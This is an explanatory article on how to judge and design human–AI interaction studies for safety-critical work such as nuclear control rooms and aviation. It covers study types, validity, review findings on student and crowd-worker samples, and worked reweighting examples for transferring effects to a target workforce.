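# Judging and designing human–AI interaction studies: sample size, task realism and transfer to safety-critical work

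## Laboratory, simulator and field studies of people working with AI

A human–AI study is an experiment or trial in which people do a task with an AI or automated system while researchers measure their performance, behaviour or opinions. Designers and regulators draw on such studies to decide how AI may be used in safety-critical work such as flying, reactor control or diagnosis, where an error can kill, injure or cause major damage. The evidence often comes from a different field. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)*, a report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that much of the commission's guidance on control room design rests on research from fields such as aviation and defence, and that this research may not apply to nuclear plants.

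In a laboratory study, a student who has never seen a reactor might sit at a laptop for an hour and judge forty plant alarms while a program suggests the cause of each. The student loses nothing by a wrong answer. A licensed crew supervises one plant for years, knows its quirks, follows written procedures and may never meet the fault that the utility bought its AI to catch. Whether a finding about the student also holds for the crew is a question of external validity, the extent to which a finding holds for people, tasks, systems and settings other than those studied. Transfer means that a finding holds in a particular workplace. That workplace, including its people, tasks and AI system, is the target setting.

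### From the laptop to the control room

Several kinds of study fall between laboratory experiments with students and field studies of working crews. Studies closer to the field generally have better task realism, which is how closely the study's task, information, time pressure and consequences match those of the work. They also cost more, have fewer participants and give researchers less control over what happens.

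Online experiments are the cheapest kind of study. Researchers recruit people through a platform such as Prolific or MTurk, randomly choose who sees AI advice, and give everyone the same short cases. Often a script supplies the advice instead of a real AI, so the researchers can decide in advance which answers will be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, warns that scripted advice may not reproduce a real system or how people behave with one. Another weakness is that some studies ask people to decide on college admissions when they have no such role in real life. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) argues that people with no stake or experience in a task put in less effort, and so behave differently from the people who would use the system.

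A microworld is a simplified computer simulation of a complex job that non-experts can learn quickly. Researchers run it in a laboratory, where they can train participants and watch them work. Ulrich (2022) describes one example, the Rancor Microworld, in *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget*. It reduces a nuclear plant to its core elements. In the first experiments, participants received an hour of training and a guided practice run. They then completed four trials, each time bringing the reactor from shutdown to producing power and recovering when the reactor or turbine tripped without cause. These trips were mild disturbances because no pump or sensor had failed; later versions added component faults and written procedures. Microworlds also exist for teams, and Cooke and Gorman (2013), in *Microworld Experimentation with Teams*, place them between the uncontrolled field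 study and the artificial psychology laboratory. Microworlds leave out the details of a particular plant. Ulrich considers Rancor well suited to finding general usability problems but poorly suited to testing whether a display supports specific operations.

Part-task simulators reproduce only part of a plant's or an aircraft's behaviour, usually with instruments that look like the real ones. Researchers can make one by cutting down a complete simulator. Hughes and colleagues did this with software the NRC had bought, which models a whole generic reactor plant. For experiments with students, the team kept two control panels and gave each 113 instruments and controls. They shortened the labels to about seven characters, because the long codes operators understand are arbitrary to students. In pilot runs, the simulated plant reacted to whatever participants did, so the researchers lost control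 over what each person faced. They therefore disconnected the physics and used scripts to move the gauges at rates true to the real process.

Each student played one reactor operator in a crew of three, alongside an actor and an experimenter who played the supervisor. The students checked instruments, watched a gauge for changes and worked controls. They did not assess what was wrong with the plant or plan a response, because both take knowledge that students lack. The study therefore left out the part of the job where an AI that diagnoses faults would be used.

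A full-scope simulator reproduces a whole control room or cockpit and the behaviour of the plant or aircraft behind it. U.S. rules require every nuclear licensee to keep a replica of its control room for training, but researchers struggle to get access to them. The NRC considered using the simulators at its own training centre or borrowing a utility's, but dropped both ideas because training filled the schedule and few trained operators had time to take part. The resulting samples are small, which lowers statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Realism also makes results noisier. Hughes and colleagues point out that a crew can reach a good outcome by many routes, and that two crews who take different routes are no longer doing the same task. Aviation researchers have the same trouble. Burian, Pruchnicki and Christopher (2011),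 in *Designing Realistic, Full-Mission, Human-in-the-Loop Aviation Simulation Studies*, call the design of simulator research intimidating even for experienced researchers. Simulators also lack real danger, and crews enter them expecting something to go wrong.

In a field trial, people use the AI in their actual work, ideally with wards, shifts or sites randomly assigned to get it. The people, stakes and interruptions are real, but researchers have less control over the conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what can go wrong: staff in the comparison group start using the tool informally, colleagues share its output, the vendor updates the model halfway through, or early enthusiasm lifts performance and then fades. Dangerous events may also never occur during the trial, and researchers cannot disable a reactor's cooling to test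 whether the AI helps.

The methods have different weaknesses, so researchers combine them. Hughes and colleagues planned to test non-operators first to find error-prone situations and sensitive measures, then try to replicate the findings in full-scale simulators or with reactor operators. Ulrich places the microworld in the middle of a design project. Operators first comment on a prototype, students then look for usability problems in the microworld, and operators finally test the revised version in the full-scope simulator.

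### Internal, construct and external validity

Suppose thirty students diagnose the forty alarms with the adviser and thirty without it, and those with it name the right fault more often. Someone who wants to put the adviser in a control room has to ask three separate questions about that difference.

Internal validity concerns whether the adviser caused the difference in results between the groups. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the study still cannot isolate the adviser's effect if the adviser group also received a troubleshooting checklist, or if students in the other group secretly opened a chatbot in a second window.

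Construct validity concerns whether the names researchers use fit what they did. Calling a score "diagnostic skill" may be wrong, because a student who copies every suggestion scores well without diagnosing anything. The 2026 guidelines call a causal effect on a badly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question". *A Critical Assessment of Our Assumptions* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a chapter by the methodologists whose scheme the guidelines adopt, also treats the naming of participants and settings as a matter of construct validity. A paper that calls its sixty students "operators" is probably mislabelling them.

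External validity remains open even when the study passes on both other counts. The study doesn't show whether the adviser would also help a licensed crew, when real alarms arrive in clusters, or after the vendor has retrained the model. A change in the size of the benefit may matter little. Shadish, Cook and Campbell regard the conditions that reverse an effect as usually the most important, because a treatment that helps in some circumstances may then do harm in others. This could plausibly happen with the adviser, since students who know nothing gain from almost any hint, whereas a crew who already recognise most faults could lose time checking wrong suggestions.

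The fourth type of validity in the scheme, statistical conclusion validity, concerns whether the data are good and plentiful enough to show an effect and estimate its size. Strength in one of the four types doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, doubling the number of students in a study makes the estimate for students more precise, but doesn't show whether the result holds for other people.

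### What the machine takes over and how people respond

Much of the relevant research predates current AI and uses the term "automation". The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the U.S. aviation regulator's design standard, defines this as a device or system that independently performs a function that a human used to perform. The alarm adviser fits that definition. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) use the word more narrowly, for systems that do a well-defined job within limits their designers set. They distinguish these from autonomy, which can learn, adapt and direct some of its own actions. The difference matters for external validity because a finding about a predictable autopilot may not hold for a system whose next action its user cannot foresee.

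Degree of automation is how much of a task the machine performs. *What to Automate* (2013) calls its two components type and level. Type is the mental step the machine supports, usually listed as acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out. Level is how control is divided between person and machine at that step. An alarm system that only sorts messages by urgency has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the system also names the probable fault, higher still if it recommends a procedure, and high overall if it closes a valve itself unless the operator objects within thirty seconds. Two products sold as "AI support for operators" may be at opposite ends of this range, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

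As automation increases, the person's job shifts from doing the task to supervising the machine. Researchers therefore want to know whether the supervisor still has situation awareness, which is knowledge of what the system is doing now and what it will do next. The standard definition, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, appears in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) and has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. An operator who sees a tank level falling has reached the first level, one who understands that a pipe is leaking has reached the second, and one who knows that the pump will run dry in ten minutes has reached the third. Each team member needs the awareness that their own duties require, so the person at the pump controls must know about the leak even if a colleague has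 already noticed it.

Workload is the mental demand a task places on a person, relative to what that person can handle. Researchers measure it to learn how busy the operator is and whether the operator has spare capacity to handle an unexpected event. They commonly use a questionnaire, most often the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Some also record heart or brain activity. A person can have both low workload and poor situation awareness, for instance after an uneventful hour in which the machine did all the work.

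Reliance is what a person does with an AI's advice or action, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See, separates the two. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because engaging it takes too long in an emergency, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people did. Over-reliance means depending on automation where it is wrong or beyond its limits. Lee and See call this misuse, and they call the rejection of capable automation disuse. Their examples come from outside the laboratory. In two cases of misuse, pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected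 automatic controllers that could have helped them.

### Why safety-critical work is a hard target

Reactor operators are unusual in that they hold licences and train repeatedly on a replica of their own control room. They have a store of knowledge to check an AI's suggestion against, and may also have habits that a newcomer would not.

Reactor operators also work in crews. In an emergency at an American reactor, a senior operator directs at least two others through written emergency procedures. Whoever receives an instruction repeats it back in paraphrase, and whoever gave it confirms. This way of working can stop a wrong AI suggestion before anyone acts on it, but it can also delay a correct one. An experiment with one person at one screen cannot detect either effect.

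The rarity of errors is another problem. Suppose the alarm adviser is wrong once in a thousand cases. If errors are independent, about 96 of every 100 forty-alarm sessions will contain none, so a researcher who wants to see how people cope with errors must plant them far more often than the real system makes them. The severe accident that justifies the investment is rarer still. A higher average score is also not a good result if the few remaining errors are the catastrophic ones.

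Safety-critical jobs also differ from one another in pace. Pilots respond to events within milliseconds to seconds, while events in a nuclear control room can unfold over hours or days. Hughes and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to doubt that workload measures from the cockpit mean the same thing in a nuclear plant. Using professionals as participants therefore does not establish that a study's results apply to a different profession.

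Researchers disagree about how far all this undermines simpler experiments. Hughes and colleagues reason that operators share the basic mechanisms of perception and thought with everyone else, so novices should be able to stand in for experts. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning want their field to move away from constrained artificial situations, and accept that models of automation built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Hughes and colleagues had their students only check, watch and operate controls. They left out diagnosis and planning, the tasks that depend most on knowledge of the plant and in which students differ most from operators.

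## What the published studies look like and why

In most of the human–AI studies covered by systematic reviews, students or online workers did a simulated task. For a systematic review, researchers search databases by a fixed procedure and record the same details of every study that meets their criteria. No single review covers the whole field. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) points out that the experiments come from several research communities, which ask different questions and use different methods.

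### Who takes part, and in what

Four reviews give usable counts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers experiments on transparency, meaning displays that show operators what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* (O'Neill) reviews teams in which software has its own role alongside people and some freedom to act. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used the broadest search, for any experiment on "human-AI teaming" or "human-AI collaboration".

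| Review | Studies and period | Participants | Tasks and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* | 22, from 2018 to 2025 | Lay people or crowd workers in 20 studies; 309 people per study on average | Education 7, business 7, leisure 5; simulated AI in 7 |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17, from 2000 to January 2021 | Non-experts in 12 studies (71%), experts in 4, unstated in 1; 10 to 176 people per study | Military 9, driving 2, civil defence 2, civil aviation 2, nuclear 1, robotics 1 |
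| O'Neill | 76, any date up to 2020 | Student teams put together for the study | All simulations; military or emergency tasks in 57 |
| Kargarnovin and colleagues | 104, from 2015 to August 2025 | Not listed | No specific industry 22%, gaming 19%, aviation and defence 12%, emergency response 11%, healthcare 9% |

The main weakness of the reliance experiments is a lack of participants who do the job, rather than small samples. In about 45% of the experiments, the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise, and only half of the papers acknowledge the use of laypeople on such tasks as a limitation. The experiments averaged 309 participants, although sample sizes varied widely (standard deviation 274).

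The transparency review is more troubling for safety-critical work. Van de Merwe and colleagues set out to include only studies of users in safety-critical domains, but 12 of the 17 studies recruited non-experts, typically university students or local people who took part for course credit or money. Of the four expert studies, two used car drivers, one used licensed nuclear operators and one used airline pilots. None of the four was a military study, although more than half of the topics were military. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, but most of the support for this comes from people who had never done the work in question. They also advise caution about the smaller samples.

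O'Neill's review was open to field studies and case studies, but none met its criteria. Thirty-three of its 76 articles used one of two military simulation platforms. In the more common one, three teammates act as a drone's pilot, navigator and photographer and must photograph points along a route. Most of the software teammates could communicate only in very limited ways, or were people pretending to be software (the Wizard of Oz technique). The 76 articles also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the reviewers counted articles separately if they analysed different variables from the same data. The search ended in 2020, so the review includes none of the later studies with current AI systems.

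### High-stakes topics in low-stakes settings

Aviation, defence, emergency response and healthcare together make up 32% of the studies in the 2026 teaming review, but the share of evidence that comes from safety-critical work may be smaller. The reviewers gave each study one domain according to its "main task setting or intended use context", so an experiment on triage would count as healthcare whether nurses did it in an emergency department or students did it on laptops. The table that lists the 104 studies has no column for who took part.

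The review applies its domain labels loosely. It puts one paper under healthcare and another under gaming, although both used the experimental platform CAJA to study how well people learn to predict an AI's mistakes.

Kargarnovin and colleagues also report a shift since 2020 from demonstrations in controlled settings towards applied, higher-stakes work. They infer it from a map that colours each keyword by the average publication year of the papers that use it. "Healthcare" and "trust" are among the keywords with more recent averages. This is decent evidence that researchers now write about hospitals more often, but very weak evidence that they test people in hospitals more often.

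The review also lacks a formal quality appraisal, although assessing study quality was one stated reason for choosing a systematic review over a scoping review, which maps a topic without grading the studies. The stated reason for the omission is that the methods were too varied for a single scoring tool. The review relied instead on its entry rules, which required peer review, human participants and relevance to the topic. Those rules keep out opinion pieces, but a badly confounded experiment can satisfy all three. The percentages therefore show which topics researchers have chosen, and designers can't use them to judge how strong the evidence is in any one domain.

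Some researchers use wording to make up for the lack of real stakes. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants made one round of diagnoses alone and another with AI recommendations, and the experimenters framed the risk to reinforce the stakes. Such framing may make participants more careful, but no real patient goes untreated if a diagnosis is wrong.

A paper's methods section is a better guide to what a study involved than its title or domain label. It should state who took part, what they did, whether the AI was real and what consequences a mistake had. Two experiments from the transparency review show how much these details can differ. In one, airline pilots checked an automated planner's advice on where to divert aircraft that could not land at their destination. In the other, participants watched a video feed of a robotic squad member and looked out for threats, but could not intervene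 in what the robot did. Both experiments concern high-stakes work, but only the first used people with relevant professional knowledge, and even those pilots were acting as ground operators rather than doing their own job.

### Why the designs persist

The pattern is older than AI. *Analysis of Human Factors Engineering Experiments* (Simon, 1976), a report for the U.S. Air Force, examined 118 papers published in *Human Factors* between 1958 and 1972. Simon counted each statistical analysis as an experiment, which gave 239. The typical experiment varied two features of the equipment and used nine subjects. Many used whoever was available. When researchers did select subjects, they often went by a single label such as "Air Force pilot" and ignored flying hours or aircraft type.

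Simon then sent the authors a questionnaire and got answers about 94 papers. Only 31% of these papers had directly influenced the design of a real system, as far as their authors knew or believed. One author replied that "the experiment was fun and we learned a few things", and that Simon was the first person to show any sign of having read even the title. Yet for 78% of the papers, the authors said they would do the experiment the same way again, though a few added that they meant under the same circumstances. Simon partly blamed deadlines, since a thesis or a government contract generally had to be finished within a semester or a fiscal year, however large the problem was.

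Lack of access to operators, who are much harder to recruit than undergraduates or crowd workers, is still an obstacle. It was one reason the NRC dropped the idea of using full-scope simulators. A study that gets access has to take a crew away from its shift or training. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17, found similar trouble in other fields. Interviewees who worked on health said they had difficulty reaching medical specialists and patients. Another interviewee had to recruit several times because scammers had signed up for a study that required very specific qualifications.

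The survey asked respondents how much each of twelve obstacles had hindered their own research with people, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored highest at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. In the interviews, one researcher described a complete proposal for a $300,000 neuroscience study of people using AI, which could not run after the researcher lost a major grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A third said that a field study might take ten times as long and still be smaller. These are individual estimates, but a gap of that size would push almost anyone with a deadline towards a benchmark, which tests the AI without any people.

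Publication habits are harder to establish as a cause. Respondents gave the effect on publications a score of only 1.0, and the effect on their careers 0.93. These scores are evidence against journals and hiring committees being the main problem, but a shortage of time may itself come from the pressure to publish quickly. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study with human participants and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work gives a good result. The survey also asked what stops researchers from studying people at all, and those who already run experiments may have different reasons for running them on students.

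The way researchers measure reliance also shapes study design. In 20 of the 22 reliance studies, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* explains that this sequence has become standard because the usual measures require the answer the person would have given without help. In a control room, the AI's diagnosis may appear together with the alarm, so the operator never forms that first answer. A researcher who wants results comparable with earlier papers has a reason to keep the less realistic procedure.

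Another cause is how much AI researchers value studies with human participants. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate how useful different methods would be against four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of human skills. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated methods with human participants 0.74 points more useful than methods without them. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller.

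Some of the doubts are well founded. Interviewees complained that existing trials of people working with AI are badly designed and poorly controlled, that studies measure trust in questionable ways, and that developers update models too often to run a human study on every version. Other doubts have more to do with unfamiliarity and status. Technical researchers scored uncertainty about methods at 1.9 as an obstacle, while sociotechnical researchers scored it at 0.87. One interviewee's mentors opposed working with human subjects. Another interviewee, a theorist, feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as women's work. The low status of human studies and their weak design plausibly reinforce each other, because researchers who never learn the methods run poor studies, which then seem to justify the low opinion.

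The same survey suggests that researchers would do better work if they could. In every group, respondents valued research with people more than they practised it, and they wanted field studies more than laboratory ones. But the sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because most respondents came through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and those who agreed to an interview were likely to be involved in human research already. The respondents also did not run cockpit or control room experiments for a living, so their answers explain the habits of AI researchers better than those of human factors laboratories.

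### The case for cheap studies

Several of Simon's respondents disagreed that an experiment should serve a particular system. One wrote that experiments are "almost always science not engineering", and that designers rarely have time to run any. This objection has some merit, because a finding about how people respond to wrong advice could inform many systems, whereas a test of one display in one control room informs only that control room. Simon accepted that university research needs no immediate application, but thought that the oversimplified tasks in much so-called basic research would never help anyone solve a real problem.

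Simple experiments have challenged at least one assumption that matters for design. Developers of explainable AI, which shows users the reasons behind a system's output, assumed that transparency would improve decisions. Bo and colleagues recount that experiments then showed explanations can increase over-reliance and make decisions worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that over-reliance is a frequent finding, and nearly all the studies it covers used lay participants. Because the assumption was about people in general, studies of crowd workers were enough to cast doubt on it, but they can't show whether a given explanation would mislead an experienced radiologist.

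Very small studies can be worthwhile too. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues argued that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the questions are good and the work is careful. Ten operators talking through a prototype may well reveal that it hides a reading they need in an emergency, though they cannot show how often crews would miss that reading.

Cheap studies are therefore a reasonable way to explore a new question, provided that somebody later tests the answer on the intended people and tasks. Hughes and colleagues planned their work with students on that basis. The older record on follow-up is discouraging. For 63% of the papers in Simon's survey, the authors reported no follow-up experiment. Simon also asked how the follow-ups that sought more information were designed, and got a clear answer for 28 papers. About 24 of these follow-ups combined some of the old variables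 with new ones, and only one repeated the original study with a different range of conditions.

Leaving realism until later may also make findings less consistent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* observes that the studies with the most consistent findings typically gave people tasks very close to their real ones. The studies also differed in many other ways, so realism may not be the cause. If it is, a series of cheap experiments with conflicting results could cost more than one good experiment with operators.

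## Stating the claim and the workplace it is meant for

Anyone running or judging a human–AI study should first write down the claim it needs to support and the target setting in which that claim must hold. "AI advice helps operators" is too vague to compare with anything. A usable version would be "licensed crews at this plant will miss fewer faults with version 3 of the alarm adviser than without it". Calling a study "realistic" does not specify the target setting. In *Representative Design*, the psychologist Hammond (1998) dismisses the "real world" as an absurd concept because researchers use it to suggest that their results will generalise without saying which conditions their experiment reproduces.

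The next step is to compare the study with the workplace. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, list four ways the two can differ: people, setting, treatment and outcomes. In a human–AI study, the treatment is the AI system and any training in using it. It helps to separate the task from the setting and to add time, which gives six comparisons. Here they are for the student experiment with the alarm adviser.

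| | Study | Target setting | How the difference could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Sixty students with an hour's training | Licensed crews | Crews recognise many faults without help |
| Task | Name the cause of forty separate alarms | Diagnose clusters of alarms while running the plant | Checking a suggestion takes time from other duties |
| AI system | Scripted advice, wrong in ten of the forty cases | Trained model, wrong about once in a thousand cases | Operators may stop checking advice that is nearly always right |
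| Setting | One person at one screen | Control room with a supervisor and written procedures | A colleague may catch a wrong suggestion |
| Outcome | Share of faults named correctly | Faults missed, weighted by the damage they do | A few serious misses may outweigh many trivial ones |
| Time | One session with one version | Years of use and several updates | Users' habits and the model both change |

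The last column matters most because a difference does no harm unless it changes the effect, but researchers tend to leave this column out. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that listing threats makes an author look prudent, whereas stating the assumptions under which a result would carry over invites criticism. That criticism is useful here because a plant engineer can dispute or test an assumption such as "crews gain as much from a correct suggestion as students do", but can do nothing with the bare statement that the participants were students.

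The age of a finding matters more in AI research than in most fields. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that when the subject of study changes quickly, the decay of knowledge can be a large source of error. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* recounts a similar debate from decades ago, in which the psychologist Gergen claimed that findings about social behaviour do not stay true and Schlenker called this view unduly pessimistic. In human–AI studies, how long a finding holds probably depends on the claim. How much an AI adviser helps may change with its next release, while people's difficulty in noticing a rare error should last longer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of people, task, organisation and AI system,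 and asks researchers to say what further evidence would justify extending the claim.

### Four kinds of claim

People use studies to support four kinds of claim, each of which needs different evidence: that an effect can occur, that it has a certain direction, that it has a certain size, or that it is absent or too small to matter.

One well-controlled experiment, even under unusual conditions, may be enough to show that an effect can occur. If students accept an AI's wrong diagnosis that contradicts the gauge in front of them, and students without the AI read the gauge correctly, then AI advice can lead people to overlook plain evidence. A designer could reasonably look for the same behaviour in a full-scope simulator. The experiment does not show how often this happens, or that licensed crews do it at all.

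A claim about direction, for example that the adviser reduces misses, has to hold despite the differences between the study and the workplace. Researchers can test this by including both students and operators, easy and hard faults, and more than one measure of success, then checking whether the benefit ever becomes a harm. If the direction stays the same across these tests, a reversal in the workplace is less likely, provided the tests include the differences most likely to cause one.

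Claims about the size of an effect are more demanding because decisions depend on the number. If a utility removes one operator from each shift because the adviser is expected to cut misses by 10 percentage points, a true reduction of 3 points could leave the plant less safe. The possible improvement also depends on how many faults people miss without advice. Students who miss 30% of faults alone and 20% with advice have improved by 10 points, but operators who miss only 4% alone cannot improve by more than 4. A study meant to predict the size of an effect therefore needs people, cases and measures close to those of the workplace, or a defensible way of correcting for the differences.

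The fourth claim, for instance that introducing the adviser does not make crews miss more faults, often matters most for safety. To support it, researchers must decide beforehand how much harm they would tolerate, and then show that the true harm is smaller. Suppose the plant will accept at most 2 extra misses per hundred faults. A study finds no difference on average, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 6 fewer misses to 6 more, which includes three times the tolerable harm. An interval from 1 fewer to 1 more would support the claim, though only for the conditions in the study. Those conditions must also allow the harm to appear. Participants who never receive wrong advice can't follow it, and an hour-long session is too short for them to lose a skill.

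### Adjusting for a different workforce

When an effect differs between groups of people, and the study and the workplace have different proportions of each group, researchers can correct the average by reweighting:

**effect in the target = sum over all subgroups of (effect in the subgroup × subgroup's share of the target)**

Pearl and Bareinboim use what they call a transport formula to estimate an effect in one population from a trial in another. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles has measured a treatment's effect in each age group, and someone wants to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. The formula multiplies each age group's effect by that group's share of New York's population and adds up the results. Demographers have made similar corrections for about a century.

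Now suppose that the alarm adviser cuts misses by 10 points among novices but adds 2 points among experts, who lose time checking suggestions they did not need. In the study, 80% of participants are novices:

- Study: (0.80 × 10) + (0.20 × −2) = 8.0 − 0.4 = a benefit of 7.6 points.
- Workplace with 95% experts: (0.05 × 10) + (0.95 × −2) = 0.5 − 1.9 = a harm of 1.4 points.

The study's average of 7.6 accurately describes its own participants, but the average effect in the workplace is negative. With these effects, the adviser neither helps nor harms on average when one worker in six is a novice, and it does harm on average in any workforce with fewer novices.

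Readers can make this correction only if the paper reports results for each subgroup. They should also check how many people each subgroup contains. In a study of sixty people, the 20% who are experts number only twelve, perhaps six with the adviser and six without. Their result gets 95% of the weight in the workplace estimate, so the predicted harm is far less certain than an average over all sixty people would be. If the adviser in fact cut experts' misses by 2 points, misses in the workplace would fall by 2.4 points.

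### When reweighting fails

The formula requires an effect for every subgroup in the target. If the study had included no experts, there would be no effect to multiply by 0.95. Using the novices' 10 points instead would assume, without evidence, that the adviser helps experts as much as it helps novices. A cautious analyst might assume only that the adviser changes experts' misses by at most 10 points in either direction. The predicted effect in the workplace would then range from a harm of 9 points to a benefit of 10, which is too wide to help anyone decide whether to install the adviser.

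An unmeasured factor can be harder to spot because the formula still gives a single, precise-looking answer. Degtiar and Rose state that researchers must have measured every characteristic that changes the effect and differs between the study and the target. Suppose that half of the experts in the adviser study came from the type of plant in the simulation and half from other types. With the adviser, misses rose by 6 points among the first half, who knew the plant well, and fell by 2 points among the others. The average is still a 2-point harm, but the researchers recorded only that the participants were experts, not which type of plant they knew. At the target plant every expert knows the plant well, so the true result is (0.05 × 10) + (0.95 × −6) = −5.2, a harm of 5.2 points instead of the predicted 1.4. If all the experts there had been new to that type of plant, the adviser would have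 brought a benefit of 2.4 points.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same problem arises when researchers measure a stand-in for the factor that matters. In a variation on the Los Angeles trial, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and age determines how people respond. If New Yorkers are older or younger than Angelenos with the same language skills, reweighting by skill gives the wrong answer. Years of service could mislead in the same way if the factor that matters is the number of real faults an operator has handled, since ten quiet years at one plant may bring less practice than two busy years at another.

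Researchers also cannot use this formula with subgroups that the AI itself alters. For example, it would be a mistake to split participants by the workload they reported after using the adviser and then reweight by the crew's workload. The adviser may work partly by changing workload, and if it does, the overall effect is no longer a simple average of the effects at each workload level. Experience gained before the study avoids this problem because the AI cannot alter it.

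Most methods of this kind correct only for differences between people. Degtiar and Rose note that these methods assume that the treatment and the way outcomes are measured are the same in both places, and that taking part in a study does not itself change how people respond. Reweighting addresses the first row of the table above, and the other five need argument or further evidence.

Adding participants at the same few sites can't fully show how differences between sites change an effect. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, try to predict the effect of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. Six sites allow at most five independent comparisons, but the analysis has nine terms describing how lending conditions might alter the effect. At least four combinations of those terms therefore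 remain unknown, however many households each trial enrols.

Their smallest example, with two sites, also applies to control rooms. Suppose the adviser cuts misses by 3 points at plant A and by 15 at plant B, which has newer displays and more frequent alarms. The two features together account for the extra 12 points, but nobody can tell how much each contributes. The target plant has the newer displays and the lower alarm rate. If engineers assume that neither feature alone changes the effect by more than 10 points, and that the two effects add up, the displays must contribute between 2 and 10 points. The adviser should then cut misses at the target plant by between 5 and 13 points. Testing another thousand operators at A and B would make the estimates of 3 and 15 more precise but would not narrow the range for the target plant. Testing at a third plant with only one of the two features would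 narrow it.

Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range. This seems good practice in safety-critical work, where there may be only two or three sites to learn from. A regulator can then see whether the case for an AI system depends on measurements or on a guess about displays.

### Does an experiment have to resemble the work?

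These corrections matter only if the purpose is to predict what will happen in a workplace, and many experimenters say that this is not their purpose. The psychologist Mook gave the best-known defence of their position in a 1983 article. An experiment can test whether something happens in the laboratory as a theory implies it should. An artificial finding can also be interesting because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does. Mook adds that artificiality sometimes strengthens a generalisation. If people follow wrong advice in a quiet room, with plenty of time and an explicit warning that the adviser makes mistakes, there is some reason to expect the same of people who are hurried and unwarned.

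Others had made related arguments the year before. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, argue that researchers testing theories should not try to maximise external validity in any single study. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on research into aggression, argues that the meaning participants give a situation affects generalisation, but its surface resemblance to everyday life does not. On that view, an exact copy of a control panel achieves little if participants treat the session as a game, and a plain screen may be good enough if they take the decision seriously. But the article also calls generalisation an empirical question, so it does not justify assuming that a plain screen will be enough.

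Mook's defence holds for claims that an effect can occur and for tests of theory. It does not justify putting the student study's 7.6-point benefit into a plant's business case.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik had made the opposite demand in the 1940s. He complained that psychologists worried about whether their participants represented a larger population but generalised freely from whatever tasks they had set. As an example, Hammond, a former student of Brunswik, cites a prominent study of how the examiner affects people's responses, which had many participants but only two examiners. Brunswik's remedy, representative design, was to sample tasks from the environment to which the researcher wants to generalise. In one experiment, an experimenter followed a student through her day for four weeks and stopped her 180 times, at random moments, to ask her to estimate the size of whatever she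 was looking at.

How researchers choose cases can change a result. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe an experiment, which Hoffrage co-authored, on whether people are overconfident in their general knowledge. With questions chosen in the usual way, participants were right 52.9% of the time but on average 66.7% confident, a gap of 13.8 points. With questions about randomly drawn pairs of German cities, they were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident, so the overconfidence disappeared. A later review of 130 data sets found the same pattern even after allowing for how hard the questions were. Similarly, if an experimenter picks alarms on which an AI adviser is wrong, participants' sensible habit of following its advice may look like gullibility.

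The evidence from other kinds of judgement is weaker. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh information in representative and unrepresentative cases, and six of them reported a difference. Some of these differences may come from the studies' methods. In one study, livestock experts appeared to use nine to eleven features when judging pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when judging photographs of real pigs. However, each expert saw 64 descriptions and only eight photographs, and eight judgements are too few to show whether someone is using nine features.

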